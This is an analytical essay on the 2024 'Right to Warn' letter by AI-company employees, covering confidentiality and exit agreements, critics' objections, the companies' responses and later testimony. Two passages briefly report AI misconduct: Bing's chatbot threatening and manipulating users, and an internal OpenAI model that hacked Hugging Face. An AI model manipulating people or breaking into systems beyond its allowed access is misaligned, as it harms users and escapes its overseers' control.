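# Criticisms of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter and the debate over confidentiality at AI companies

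## What did the letter ask for, and why was confidentiality the issue?

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is an open letter that thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published on 4 June 2024. Both companies are frontier AI companies, meaning they develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The signatories asked such companies not to dismiss, sue, take shares from or otherwise retaliate against staff who warn about the technology's risks. They set out four principles, and the dispute that followed was largely about the last, which would protect employees who make confidential information public after other routes have failed.

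Seven people signed the letter by name and six signed anonymously. Of the named signatories, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at Anthropic. The anonymous signatories were two former OpenAI employees and all four signatories who still worked there. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Ziegler and Kokotajlo were among the organisers, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge.

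In *OpenAI #8*, the newsletter writer Zvi took the anonymity of the current OpenAI staff as a bad sign for open criticism at the company, though he added that the signatories were a small share of everyone who had worked there. Both points seem fair. Four people withholding their names is evidence that they feared retaliation, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI would have retaliated.

### Two kinds of agreement, two kinds of information

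A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, even if the criticism is based entirely on public facts. A nondisclosure agreement is a promise not to reveal confidential information, which covers anything non-public that an employee learns at work, including internal discussions and test results. A former employee who writes a blog post calling the company's published safety report inadequate breaks a non-disparagement agreement but not a nondisclosure agreement. If she instead posts an unpublished test result without comment, she breaks only the nondisclosure agreement.

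Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and went on to lead METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thought that nondisclosure agreements did more than non-disparagement clauses to keep people quiet. Commenting on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, she pointed out that a nondisclosure agreement already rules out criticism based on what a person saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause only adds a restriction on criticism based on public information. She also listed pressures outside any contract: companies can become less willing to collaborate on research or make life harder for a critic's former colleagues, and many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

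Trade secrets are a narrower class of confidential information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it. A training technique that halves the cost of a model is an obvious candidate. A memo recording that managers cut a safety test short is also confidential, but it would be of little use to a rival. Some items are harder to classify. A test result, for example, can reveal both a hazard and how capable an unreleased model is. The distinction matters because a company's strongest argument for secrecy concerns trade secrets. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, the legal researchers Bullock and Arnold (2025) support protection for AI whistleblowers but warn that too broad a law might let disgruntled staff hand technical secrets to competitors.

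### The exit agreements at OpenAI

The letter appeared eighteen days after a scandal broke over how OpenAI treated people who resigned. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that she had seen the company's exit agreement. In the passage that the blogger Willison quotes, she wrote that it banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for life, and that even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars.

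Companies commonly offer departing staff extra money to sign such agreements, but OpenAI was offering people what they already owned. Lessig told Gazetteer SF that California law treats vested options as wages, so an employer cannot require a new promise of silence before paying them.

The LessWrong post quotes some of the wording. The employee agreed to keep the terms confidential "now and forever", to make no disparaging statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and to accept liability for all damages OpenAI might incur from a breach. The post estimates that more than 500 people might have signed. It also interprets a further clause, on interference with OpenAI's business relationships, as banning anything that could hurt the company. Hilton thought this reading too broad, and the post concedes that he might be right. Under either reading, the secrecy clause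 meant that outsiders could easily mistake former employees' silence for contentment.

Kokotajlo did not sign the paperwork. He had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024 because, he said, he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. In a statement that Zvi reproduces, he wrote that the paperwork and his exchanges with the company made it clear he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused. Gazetteer SF puts the equity's value at about $1.7 million. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support organisation AIWI, puts it at nearly $2 million and quotes his estimate that it was about 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI later, though he admitted at the time that he was not yet sure what he would say.

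OpenAI retreated quickly, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote of the provision that threatened to do so, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". According to AIWI, Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the clawback terms. On 23 May the company wrote to former staff. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it promised not to cancel any vested equity, whether or not the person had signed, and to drop non-disparagement language from its exit paperwork. It also said it would release former employees from existing non-disparagement agreements "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had made the same promise in return.

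OpenAI sent former employees two kinds of message about their agreements. One released them from an obligation. The other said that the company did not intend to enforce the agreement, which left the obligation in place and the company free to change its mind. Saunders quoted an email of the second kind, in which OpenAI said that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, quoted one that released him outright from non-disparagement. Barnes received a mixture of the two, and noted that any change to her original agreement needed both parties' signatures, which an informal email lacked. Schlatter was free to criticise OpenAI but thought that he still could not mention that he had ever promised not to, so he asked the company for permission and got it.

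In practice the retreat was probably wide. Piper, whose comment Zvi quotes, was confident that OpenAI had retracted the contract for most people, though some who signed before 2019 had to ask. The legal position is murkier. OpenAI described its policy to a group of senators on 31 July 2024, and two accounts of that one letter differ on exactly this point. Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of Congress who wrote to Altman the following week, report OpenAI as saying that it had "voided" the provisions for all current and former employees. A syndicated report on NDTV has the company pledging not to enforce them, except where they were mutual. Bullock and Arnold add that OpenAI's promise did nothing to stop it, or any other frontier AI company, from proposing similar contracts in future. (Anthropic had non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements too. One of its co-founders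 said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.)

None of this changed the nondisclosure agreements. Kokotajlo had refused to sign the exit paperwork, but he was still bound by the confidentiality he had promised when he joined OpenAI. Hilton explained that OpenAI's sign-on agreements had also let the company take vested equity from anyone it fired for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. He gave OpenAI credit for recently withdrawing this clause. The company could still fire employees who disclosed confidential information and sue them for damages.

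### Why the signatories wanted more

By June, a former employee could probably call OpenAI reckless but could not safely say what he had seen there that made him think so. The signatories wrote that AI companies hold much non-public information about their systems' capabilities, the adequacy of their protective measures and the likelihood of various harms. The companies had only weak obligations to share any of it with governments and none to share it with the public. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required AI companies to report development and safety-testing plans to the Department of Commerce, as TIME pointed out, but they did not have to publish them. The signatories did not trust every company to volunteer the rest, because of the money at stake, and they did not think special corporate structures would fix that incentive.

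That left employees as some of the few people able to hold the companies to account, but under their confidentiality agreements they could raise concerns only with the companies themselves. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. Bullock and Arnold agree that this gap in legal protection exists.

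Hilton made the most concrete case for the letter. OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework, a voluntary public commitment on how it would test its models for dangerous abilities, and he thought it was well drafted. But if the team responsible for the tests did not get enough time to do them properly, the company would be breaking a public promise, probably without breaking any law. The public would not know, and an employee who did could turn only to the company. Nanda's reason was more general. He said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers, and that he signed partly to show that the request was not aimed at OpenAI alone.

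### The four principles

All four are commitments that the signatories wanted companies to make voluntarily.

The first principle deals with the May scandal. A company would not make or enforce any agreement that bars criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. Because the principle covers enforcement, it also applies to agreements that people have already signed. It does not cover criticism on other subjects, such as pay.

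Under the second, the company would set up a "verifiably anonymous" process for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. A purely internal channel would not satisfy this request.

Under the third principle, companies would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns about their technology with the same bodies or with the public, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property are appropriately protected. An employee could say publicly that she thinks a model is unsafe, but could not publish the method for building it.

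The fourth principle goes further. The company would not retaliate against people who "publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed". The signatories then attached conditions. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and they made the order of steps depend on what the company has built:

- Where an adequate anonymous process to the board, regulators and an independent organisation exists, employees should raise the concern there first.
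- If they have done so and the process has failed, the company should not punish them for going public.
- Where no such process exists, employees keep their freedom to report their concerns to the public.

Current and former employees would therefore be free to take their concerns directly to the public until their company set up the reporting process described in the second principle.

The letter leaves important points unclear. The signatories did not say who decides whether a process is adequate, or at what point it has failed. They also did not repeat the third principle's exception for trade secrets in the fourth. One can read the exception as carrying over, or read the fourth principle as covering any confidential information that bears on risk, with necessity as the only limit. The last step is also unclear, since someone can report a concern to the public without publishing the document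 behind it.

### How the companies responded

Google had almost nothing to say. A spokesman declined to comment to the New York Times, and Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME. (Zvi remarked that he preferred this to OpenAI's answer.)

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems", agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. In the statement as the press quoted it, OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected any of the four principles, but it argued that staff already had ways to speak up. Axios, in *OpenAI insiders' call*, reported that the company cited an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders. *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, a Bloomberg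 story reprinted by The Financial Gazette, also mentions regular question-and-answer sessions with the board and office hours with the leadership.

These are real channels, and OpenAI says the hotline dates from March 2024, before the letter. But they all run inside the company, and the second principle also includes an anonymous route to regulators and to an independent body. OpenAI partly met the request for a route to regulators in its July letter to the senators, when it said that its employee handbook lets staff report to any government agency. Outsiders could not easily judge whether the hotline worked. In August, Warren and Trahan wrote to Altman and asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had penalised anyone who used it.

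## Would the letter have let employees leak secrets at will?

Joshua Achiam, a researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2017, thought the letter would have let employees leak secrets at will. In a public thread addressed to the signatories, which Zvi quotes at length, he agreed that AI must have whistleblower protection, as most professions that manage risk end up with some form of it. But he objected to the fourth principle, under which companies would not retaliate against staff who publish risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed. He called the request "arbitrarily broad and underdefined" and said it amounted to "carte blanche" for safety staff to disclose whatever they personally thought right. He thought a narrower request, limited to discussing risk "without confidential material", would have been enough.

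Achiam made three independent claims: that the information itself could do harm once disclosed, that the letter's terms were too loose to restrain anyone, and that the request would damage trust inside the companies.

### Harm from the information itself

Achiam wrote that disclosures from frontier AI companies can be "outright dangerous", however good the employee's intentions. He gave no example in the passages that Zvi quotes, but some are easy to imagine. An employee who publishes a test result to prove that a model can help someone make a pathogen also tells attackers which model to steal. If she reveals that the company guards its models badly, thieves learn which company to target. She cannot take the warning back, and malicious readers see it as soon as regulators do.

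In 2024 this danger was mostly in the future. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said that summer that it would probably not be hugely harmful if someone else owned the company's latest technology, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprinted New York Times story. The danger has grown since. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (July 2026) discusses an internal OpenAI model that had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Inside details of such a system would presumably be far more useful to an attacker than those of a 2024 model.

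One reply is that most warnings do not require revealing trade secrets. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, distinguishes trade secrets from other confidential information. He gives the example of a company whose staff say openly among themselves that they do not care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee could report that without revealing how the AI works.

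The two kinds of information are harder to separate in practice. The Times story reports that in early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. So internal discussions can contain trade secrets, and someone who posts a whole thread to expose a manager's attitude may also reveal a design.

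But the story also disclosed the breach without doing obvious damage. OpenAI's executives had told staff about the breach but not the public or the FBI, and the Times learned of it from two people who discussed sensitive company information anonymously. Readers learned that the breach had happened and how the company had handled it, but nothing about the stolen designs.

Saunders's post also makes clear that the third principle's exception for trade secrets does not carry over to the fourth, which would not reassure Achiam. According to Saunders, the third principle covers confidential information related to a concern, except trade secrets, while the fourth covers all confidential information related to a concern. As a last resort, then, staff could publish trade secrets related to a concern.

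Saunders's reading also makes the third principle broader than it looks. An employee could tell the public what managers said in a meeting without trying any other route first, and the fourth principle would add little except coverage of trade secrets. A company lawyer who read Saunders's post would probably dispute Zvi's description of the first three principles as "entirely uncontroversial," though Zvi did wish the signatories luck with the third.

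Jacob Hilton's argument for the letter uses the example of a company that skimps on the safety tests it has promised, in which the evidence is confidential. Under Achiam's proposal to leave confidential material out altogether, an employee could say only that she worries about rushed testing, which anyone could say. OpenAI had also just released most former staff from agreements that banned this sort of criticism, so Achiam's version would have added little for them.

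Hilton seems right about this, but that does not mean the public must see the evidence. A regulator or an independent body could check it in confidence.

### What the fourth principle permits

"Carte blanche" exaggerates what the letter says. The fourth principle covers only "risk-related" information, so it would not protect an employee who published salary data. It applies only after other processes have failed, and the signatories ruled out releasing confidential information "unnecessarily". Another critic, Anton, parodied the letter as claiming a right to leak anything to anyone whenever "the vibes are off", and Zvi replied that the signatories were "absolutely not asking for that".

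These limits are weaker than they look. The word "unnecessarily" appears in a sentence about what the signatories accept, not in the company's commitment, so it is unclear whether a company could punish an employee for publishing ten pages when one would have been enough. The requirement to use an adequate process first also had little force in June 2024, because OpenAI's internal hotline fell short of the process that *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes. On a strict reading, if OpenAI had signed the letter then, its staff could have gone public immediately.

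The bigger gap is that the letter names nobody to decide whether a process is adequate, whether it has failed, or whether a release was necessary. Suppose an employee reports that managers cut a safety test short, and three weeks later the board replies that it has investigated and is satisfied. She may think the process has failed, because the company is still going to launch the model. The board will think it worked, because someone investigated and disagreed with her. Achiam's description is close to right if her judgement settles the question, but the principle protects nobody if the company's judgement does. A court or an outside body could decide instead, but the signatories did not ask for that.

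Saunders partly fills the gap with two examples. In his example of the principle working well, company policy allows 30 days to answer a concern. An employee called Eve reports one, hears nothing in that time, and then talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential information as possible. In his example of abuse, Eve ignores the anonymous process and posts a rant on Twitter that includes intellectual property.

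With the deadline, anyone can check whether the process has "failed" when the company doesn't respond, but the deadline doesn't settle whether an answer the employee finds inadequate also counts as a failure. Saunders also writes that companies should avoid retaliating against someone who goes public "claiming the process has failed", which suggests letting employees judge for themselves.

His more general defence is that these are "principles, not laws". They set out the direction the signatories want laws and company policies to take, and anyone who implemented them would have to work out the details. That is reasonable, since open letters are rarely as precise as contracts. Still, the signatories asked companies to commit to these principles, and a company that did so would want to know in advance what it had promised. Hilton described the request as protection for "responsibly disclosing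 risk-related concerns". Adding the word "responsibly" to the fourth principle would have helped, even without a definition.

Zvi reports that Daniel Ziegler, another signatory, defended the fallback as a way to get companies to create a reporting procedure that people would actually use. The argument, which Zvi also attributes to Saunders, is that companies probably would not do so unless failure had consequences. The fourth principle provides one by allowing staff to go straight to the public until their company creates an adequate process.

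The incentive makes sense, but it works only on a company that has already accepted the fourth principle. A company that does not want to build an independent channel has no reason to sign a promise that penalises it for not having one. Legislators, the public or the company's own staff would have to pressure it first.

### Dismissal, lost equity and lawsuits

Zvi's position was between Achiam's and the signatories'. He wanted companies to implement the first three principles "for real". He thought Achiam overstated how badly the fourth principle would go, but he rejected it as written because he did not believe any company's promise not to retaliate and expected the threat of disclosure to do a lot of damage.

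Ideally, he wrote, a regulator would receive such information in confidence. If that weren't possible, he would rely on an honour system. An employee who thinks the danger is grave enough would break the rules and accept the consequences, and other people could decide afterwards whether to reduce them. He called this a duty to warn rather than a right to warn.

Employees who expected to lose their jobs would think hard about whether they were right and which facts they needed to reveal, which would discourage careless leaks. It would also discourage well-founded warnings, especially from people with families to support or visas that depend on their employer. Zvi's model was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been ready to lose his equity, as few people would be. But Kokotajlo did this to be free to criticise, and he revealed nothing confidential, so his case doesn't show whether an honour system for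 breaking confidence would work.

Zvi thought the consequences should have limits. He distinguished between dismissal, loss of equity and a lawsuit for damages, and he thought employees could reasonably ask, at a minimum, that companies not sue or blacklist them for sounding the alarm. He did not explain the distinction further, but there are good reasons for it. A company has an ordinary reason to stop sharing secrets with someone it no longer trusts, and dismissing her does that. Taking her vested equity removes pay for work she has already done. A lawsuit can cost her more than she ever earned there. Companies can also still threaten former employees with lawsuits and loss of equity, and six of the seven named signatories were former employees.

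This suggests a compromise that neither side proposed. Companies could keep the right to dismiss staff who publish confidential information, but promise not to sue them or interfere with their vested equity if the disclosure concerned a serious risk and went no further than necessary. Somebody would still have to judge whether a disclosure met those conditions. But a company could make this promise without having to let someone who had published its secrets continue to attend its most sensitive meetings.

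### Trust inside the companies

Achiam's third claim was that the letter disrupted an informal bargain. He wrote that people at frontier companies had always been free to worry in public about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally as capable as people, and that the companies' leaders had supported this. There was "just one red line", which was sharing confidential information. He argued that product staff would not invite safety researchers to sensitive discussions if the researchers had announced that they might derail a launch or attack it later. He implied, without quite saying so, that leaders would stop tolerating public talk of risk.

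Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied to the point about product staff from her own experience. She wrote that colleagues had invited her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, knowing that she might delay or stop the launch. She said they did not want to launch with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable. She added that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for concerns about compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments.

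Her reply counters half of what Achiam said, since it is evidence that a person can object strongly in internal discussions and still be invited back, at least at Anthropic. It doesn't show whether someone who might repeat those discussions to a reporter would be invited back too. Zvi made the same distinction. He considered trying to stop a launch one believes is unsafe to be part of the job, but thought breaking confidentiality needed a much stronger reason.

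He also doubted that there was only one red line, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal is relevant to that doubt. Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems more capable than people, until the company fired him in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo, who first reported the dismissal, wrote that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over an alleged leak, though it was not clear what information they had allegedly leaked.

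Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's defences against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". He sent it to a couple of board members a few weeks later, after a major security incident. He said that the human resources department then gave him an official warning, and that when OpenAI fired him months later, it told him the memo was why this was "a firing and not a warning".

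NDTV quotes him as describing the alleged leak as "a brainstorming document" on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback. He said he had removed the sensitive material first. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028, which he said was already public.

OpenAI did not respond to Transformer, but in July a spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, said that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation", according to The Star. CryptoSlate quotes more of her statement, in which she disputed his account of the company's security, including an incident that OpenAI had "addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company". That conflicts with his account, in which the incident happened after he wrote the memo as an employee, though they may have been talking about different incidents. In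 the parts that these outlets quote, Bourgeois did not address the remark about a firing rather than a warning.

Aschenbrenner's account is detailed and OpenAI's denial is brief, but both are interested parties. If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI had a second red line against going over the leadership's heads to the board. If OpenAI is right, he crossed the line that Achiam described, but that line was stricter than "don't share confidential info" suggests, because a planning date in a document he had tried to clean up was enough to cross it. Either way, colleagues had reason to be nervous about taking a concern to the board under their own names. This supports the case for an anonymous process more than the case for publication.

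Achiam later publicly criticized OpenAI himself while working there. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the small AI policy nonprofit Encode, accused OpenAI of using its legal fight with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. OpenAI had served him with a subpoena that he said demanded his private communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reports that Achiam, by then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded in a personal capacity. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great", that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career", and that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a standard way to find out whether Encode was working with a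 competitor.

Achiam revealed nothing confidential, so he had not crossed his own red line, but he still thought he might be risking his career. This is awkward for his 2024 argument. He could consistently answer that the bargain covered talk about AGI risk, not criticism of the company's legal tactics, but many concerns about risk are also criticisms of how a company behaves.

It is hard to say whether Achiam suffered for the remark. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees elsewhere in early 2026 and gave him the title of chief futurist. 吕 (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, calls the new post nominal and says that he no longer reviewed products before launch. In July he announced that he was leaving, saying he had considered the decision for a long time but giving no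 specific reason. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists his exit among a spate of departures from the company's safety and alignment teams. None of these reports connects his change of job or his departure to the October thread, and he had kept his position for months after it.

The fear that leaders would stop tolerating public talk of risk has not come true so far. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. According to Zvi, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Neel Nanda also signed it. He had signed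 the 2024 letter as a Google DeepMind employee and still worked there.

Signing a statement that one's employer supports takes little courage, and this one contained no confidential information. The statement is therefore good evidence that the 2024 letter did not end the bargain Achiam described, but it provides no evidence about how product teams would treat colleagues under the fourth principle. Achiam also signed the statement, probably in his last days at OpenAI.

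## Did the letter say too little, and were its authors' motives suspect?

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, thought anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. In *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day as the letter, he found only one specific complaint from Daniel Kokotajlo in the accompanying New York Times story. Kokotajlo said some employees thought Microsoft had not properly tested a new version of GPT-4 before adding it to Bing. Microsoft denied it.

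Newton also complained that people who sign such letters have "surprisingly little to say about what safe development might actually look like". But he ended by saying that people who work for AI companies should be able to talk openly about what they see.

Kristian Hammond, who directs the Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence at Northwestern University, wrote in *The Open Letter* that he had expected warnings about bias and inequality, misinformation, and loss of control over autonomous systems. Instead he found a complaint about "a piece of paper they signed", which he called baffling. He wanted the letter's authors to act like the rebels in the film *Spartacus*, who stand up one after another to share their leader's fate. "What are they so worried about?" he asked. "OpenAI taking all their money?" He thought they could write books, and that smart people would always find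 something to do.

The letter mentions all three of Hammond's dangers in nearly the same words, but he is right that it doesn't develop them. It gives them one sentence and no evidence from inside the companies. His advice is less convincing, because insiders could add to the public debate mainly by describing what their companies were doing, and a nondisclosure agreement covers a book as much as an open letter.

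Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face whom Google had dismissed in 2021, liked the letter better. In Fast Company's *OpenAI insiders’ latest open letter is a warning against AI*, she said she was tired of open letters and had declined to sign several that she agreed with. In her experience, they become vague because a large group has to agree on the wording. She did not find this one "particularly wishy-washy" and thought it addressed the vital issue of accountability inside the companies. She seems right about the signatories' requests, but Newton's complaint was about their allegations.

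### The Bing test

Warren and Trahan wrote to Sam Altman in August 2024 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022, as part of a new version of Bing, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. They said Microsoft first denied this, then reversed course after a former OpenAI employee's report and questions from the press. They cited the New York Times story for what they called "Microsoft's admission."

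Microsoft's other public statements would not have helped an outsider discover this. In February 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020". That could be true and still omit a later test with GPT-4. In a description of its safety practices, Microsoft also said that its joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, presumably the board Warren and Trahan meant, reviewed models before their first release, and it listed GPT-4 among them. That could also be true, if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the test in India.

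So the one specific charge that Newton found was largely correct, but it was modest. Kokotajlo reported what other employees believed. Microsoft's admission establishes only that the test went ahead without approval, not that it harmed anyone or that the board would have refused permission.

The episode still supports the signatories' argument that the public cannot rely on companies to volunteer such information. It also complicates their account of being silenced, because Kokotajlo talked about a disputed test of an unreleased model even though the test was presumably confidential.

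### Does confidentiality explain the silence?

Newton himself suggested the obvious reply to his first complaint, that the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. But an outsider could not tell from their silence whether this was the reason or they had nothing more to say. To test the explanation, one has to check whether they already knew in June what they said later.

William Saunders, who left OpenAI in February 2024, did know more. That September, he testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said that for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, vulnerabilities would have allowed him "or hundreds of other engineers" to bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also said OpenAI had pioneered some tests for dangerous capabilities but repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour.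 His team had worked on superalignment, and he said its leaders and many of its most important researchers had quit after a struggle for resources.

The claim about access controls is much more serious than anything in the June letter. Saunders named no particular flaw and described the problem in the past tense, so his testimony would have been of little use to a thief. The claim is consistent with the 2023 breach of OpenAI's messaging systems and with Leopold Aschenbrenner's complaints about security, but the testimony doesn't prove it.

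*Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), which Saunders and Kokotajlo sent to California's governor and legislative leaders in August, is weaker evidence. They wrote it in support of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. They said that the deployment of GPT-4 in India was a "direct violation of OpenAI’s internal safety procedures". They also listed the exit agreements, the security breach, the dismissal of a colleague partly for raising security concerns, and the behaviour of Bing's chatbot, which had threatened users and tried to manipulate them. These allegations are far more specific than those in the June letter, but nearly all of them were already public, and the links supplied lead mostly to press reports and public statements. Saunders and Kokotajlo may have chosen allegations they could make without revealing anything new.

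People who never signed the letter had also kept quiet about specific events. In May 2026 Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her account that Altman once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. She said she did not believe him. Musk's lawyer made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, according to Piedmont Exedra. If Murati is right, a senior insider knew of an attempt to bypass a safety review, and the details came out in court almost two years after the letter.

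This evidence makes it plausible that confidentiality kept facts out of the letter, at least in Saunders's case, but it doesn't show what the six anonymous signatories knew.

The explanation also doesn't apply to Neel Nanda, who said he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. In the statement Zvi quotes, he argued that AGI could threaten humanity's existence, so any company trying to build it must earn the public's trust, and that a protected right to blow the whistle was "a key first step". Lawrence Lessig, the group's lawyer, made a similar argument by comparing the right to warn to fire alarms in schools, according to AIWI. People can ask for an alarm without having found a fire, so on this view the lack of allegations is not a defect in the letter, though it does mean that the letter by itself is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

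### The missing proposals

Confidentiality is a much weaker excuse for having few proposals, because a nondisclosure agreement doesn't stop a researcher from saying in general terms how a company ought to test its models. Newton pointed out that on the day the letter appeared, Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired over an alleged leak, published a 165-page document about the path to AI far beyond human ability. Newton thought the document's hypotheses couldn't be tested yet, but he preferred it to the letter because it gave a more complete view of the problem.

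The signatories did make proposals in June, but the proposals were about reporting problems rather than building AI safely. A narrow request has advantages, since people who disagree about how to make AI safe can still agree that staff should be able to report a skipped test. Adding a full safety programme might have produced the kind of vague compromise Mitchell had seen in other letters.

Some signatories filled part of the gap within a few months. In the August letter, Saunders and Kokotajlo supported requiring developers to publish a safety and security protocol, with possible penalties for developers that misled the public if harm or an imminent threat followed. Saunders told the Senate that outside testers should examine models before and after deployment, and that their results must be shared. He also wanted an independent oversight organisation and a clear point of contact for insiders.

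None of these ideas was secret, so the signatories could have included them in June. They are also mostly rules for checking companies, and don't specify which test result should stop a release or what a company should do differently when it trains a model, perhaps partly because nobody had a good answer. Saunders testified that "no one knows how to ensure that AGI systems will be safe and controlled", and that his team had to work things out as it went along.

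In their August letter, Saunders and Kokotajlo also appeared to make a concession. They praised SB 1047 for striking "a careful balance" on intellectual property, partly because it protected disclosures only to government officials, whereas the fourth principle of "Right to Warn" would have protected disclosures to the public. They may have seen the bill as a first step rather than a substitute, but they were evidently willing to support something considerably narrower than what they had asked of companies, and closer to what Zvi wanted.

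Warren and Trahan also wrote that, as of August 2024, OpenAI employees appeared to have raised their safety concerns publicly only after a product was out. Such warnings can improve the next release but come too late to stop that product's release.

### "Doomers" and interested parties

It is easier to find descriptions of the charge that the signatories were "doomers", people convinced that AI will bring catastrophe, than examples of critics making it. Newton predicted that readers who reject existential risk would take the letter as more proof that "AI doomers" issue dire warnings without compelling evidence. His own complaint was that the AI safety argument had become "a bit tedious".

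The letter's critics mostly didn't question its authors' motives. Joshua Achiam, who thought its fourth principle far too broad, called it an own goal by "smart, virtuous people". Anton, who had mocked the letter as a licence to leak, came closer to an accusation when he wrote that he couldn't tell whether he was seeing "mendacity or total lack of self-awareness". But in the remarks Zvi quotes, Anton didn't say what anyone stood to gain. When Hammond asked about money, he was accusing the authors of too little courage, not of acting for profit. Neither he nor Newton accused them of serving a rival company or effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe.

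The "doomer" description is still partly true. The letter mentions human extinction, and Kokotajlo wrote that AI systems could be "catastrophic in the long term". But the signatories also wanted support from people with other concerns. Jacob Hilton hoped to win over the open-source community and FAccT, a research community working on fairness and accountability in computing, and he said the problem was not specific to "any one flavor of risk or harm". He had some success, since Mitchell comes from AI ethics. Hammond, who was also worried about bias and inequality, remained unimpressed.

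Money mostly gave the signatories a reason to keep quiet. Kokotajlo had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement even though he expected refusing to cost him most of his family's wealth. In the August letter, he and Saunders wrote that OpenAI had demanded their silence "under threat of losing millions of dollars in vested equity". Hilton did sign a non-disparagement agreement, "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", he said, according to Fortune (2024). The threat to their equity answers Hammond's question about what the signatories were worried about, though Hilton's decision also suggests that not all of them were as willing as Kokotajlo to give up the money.

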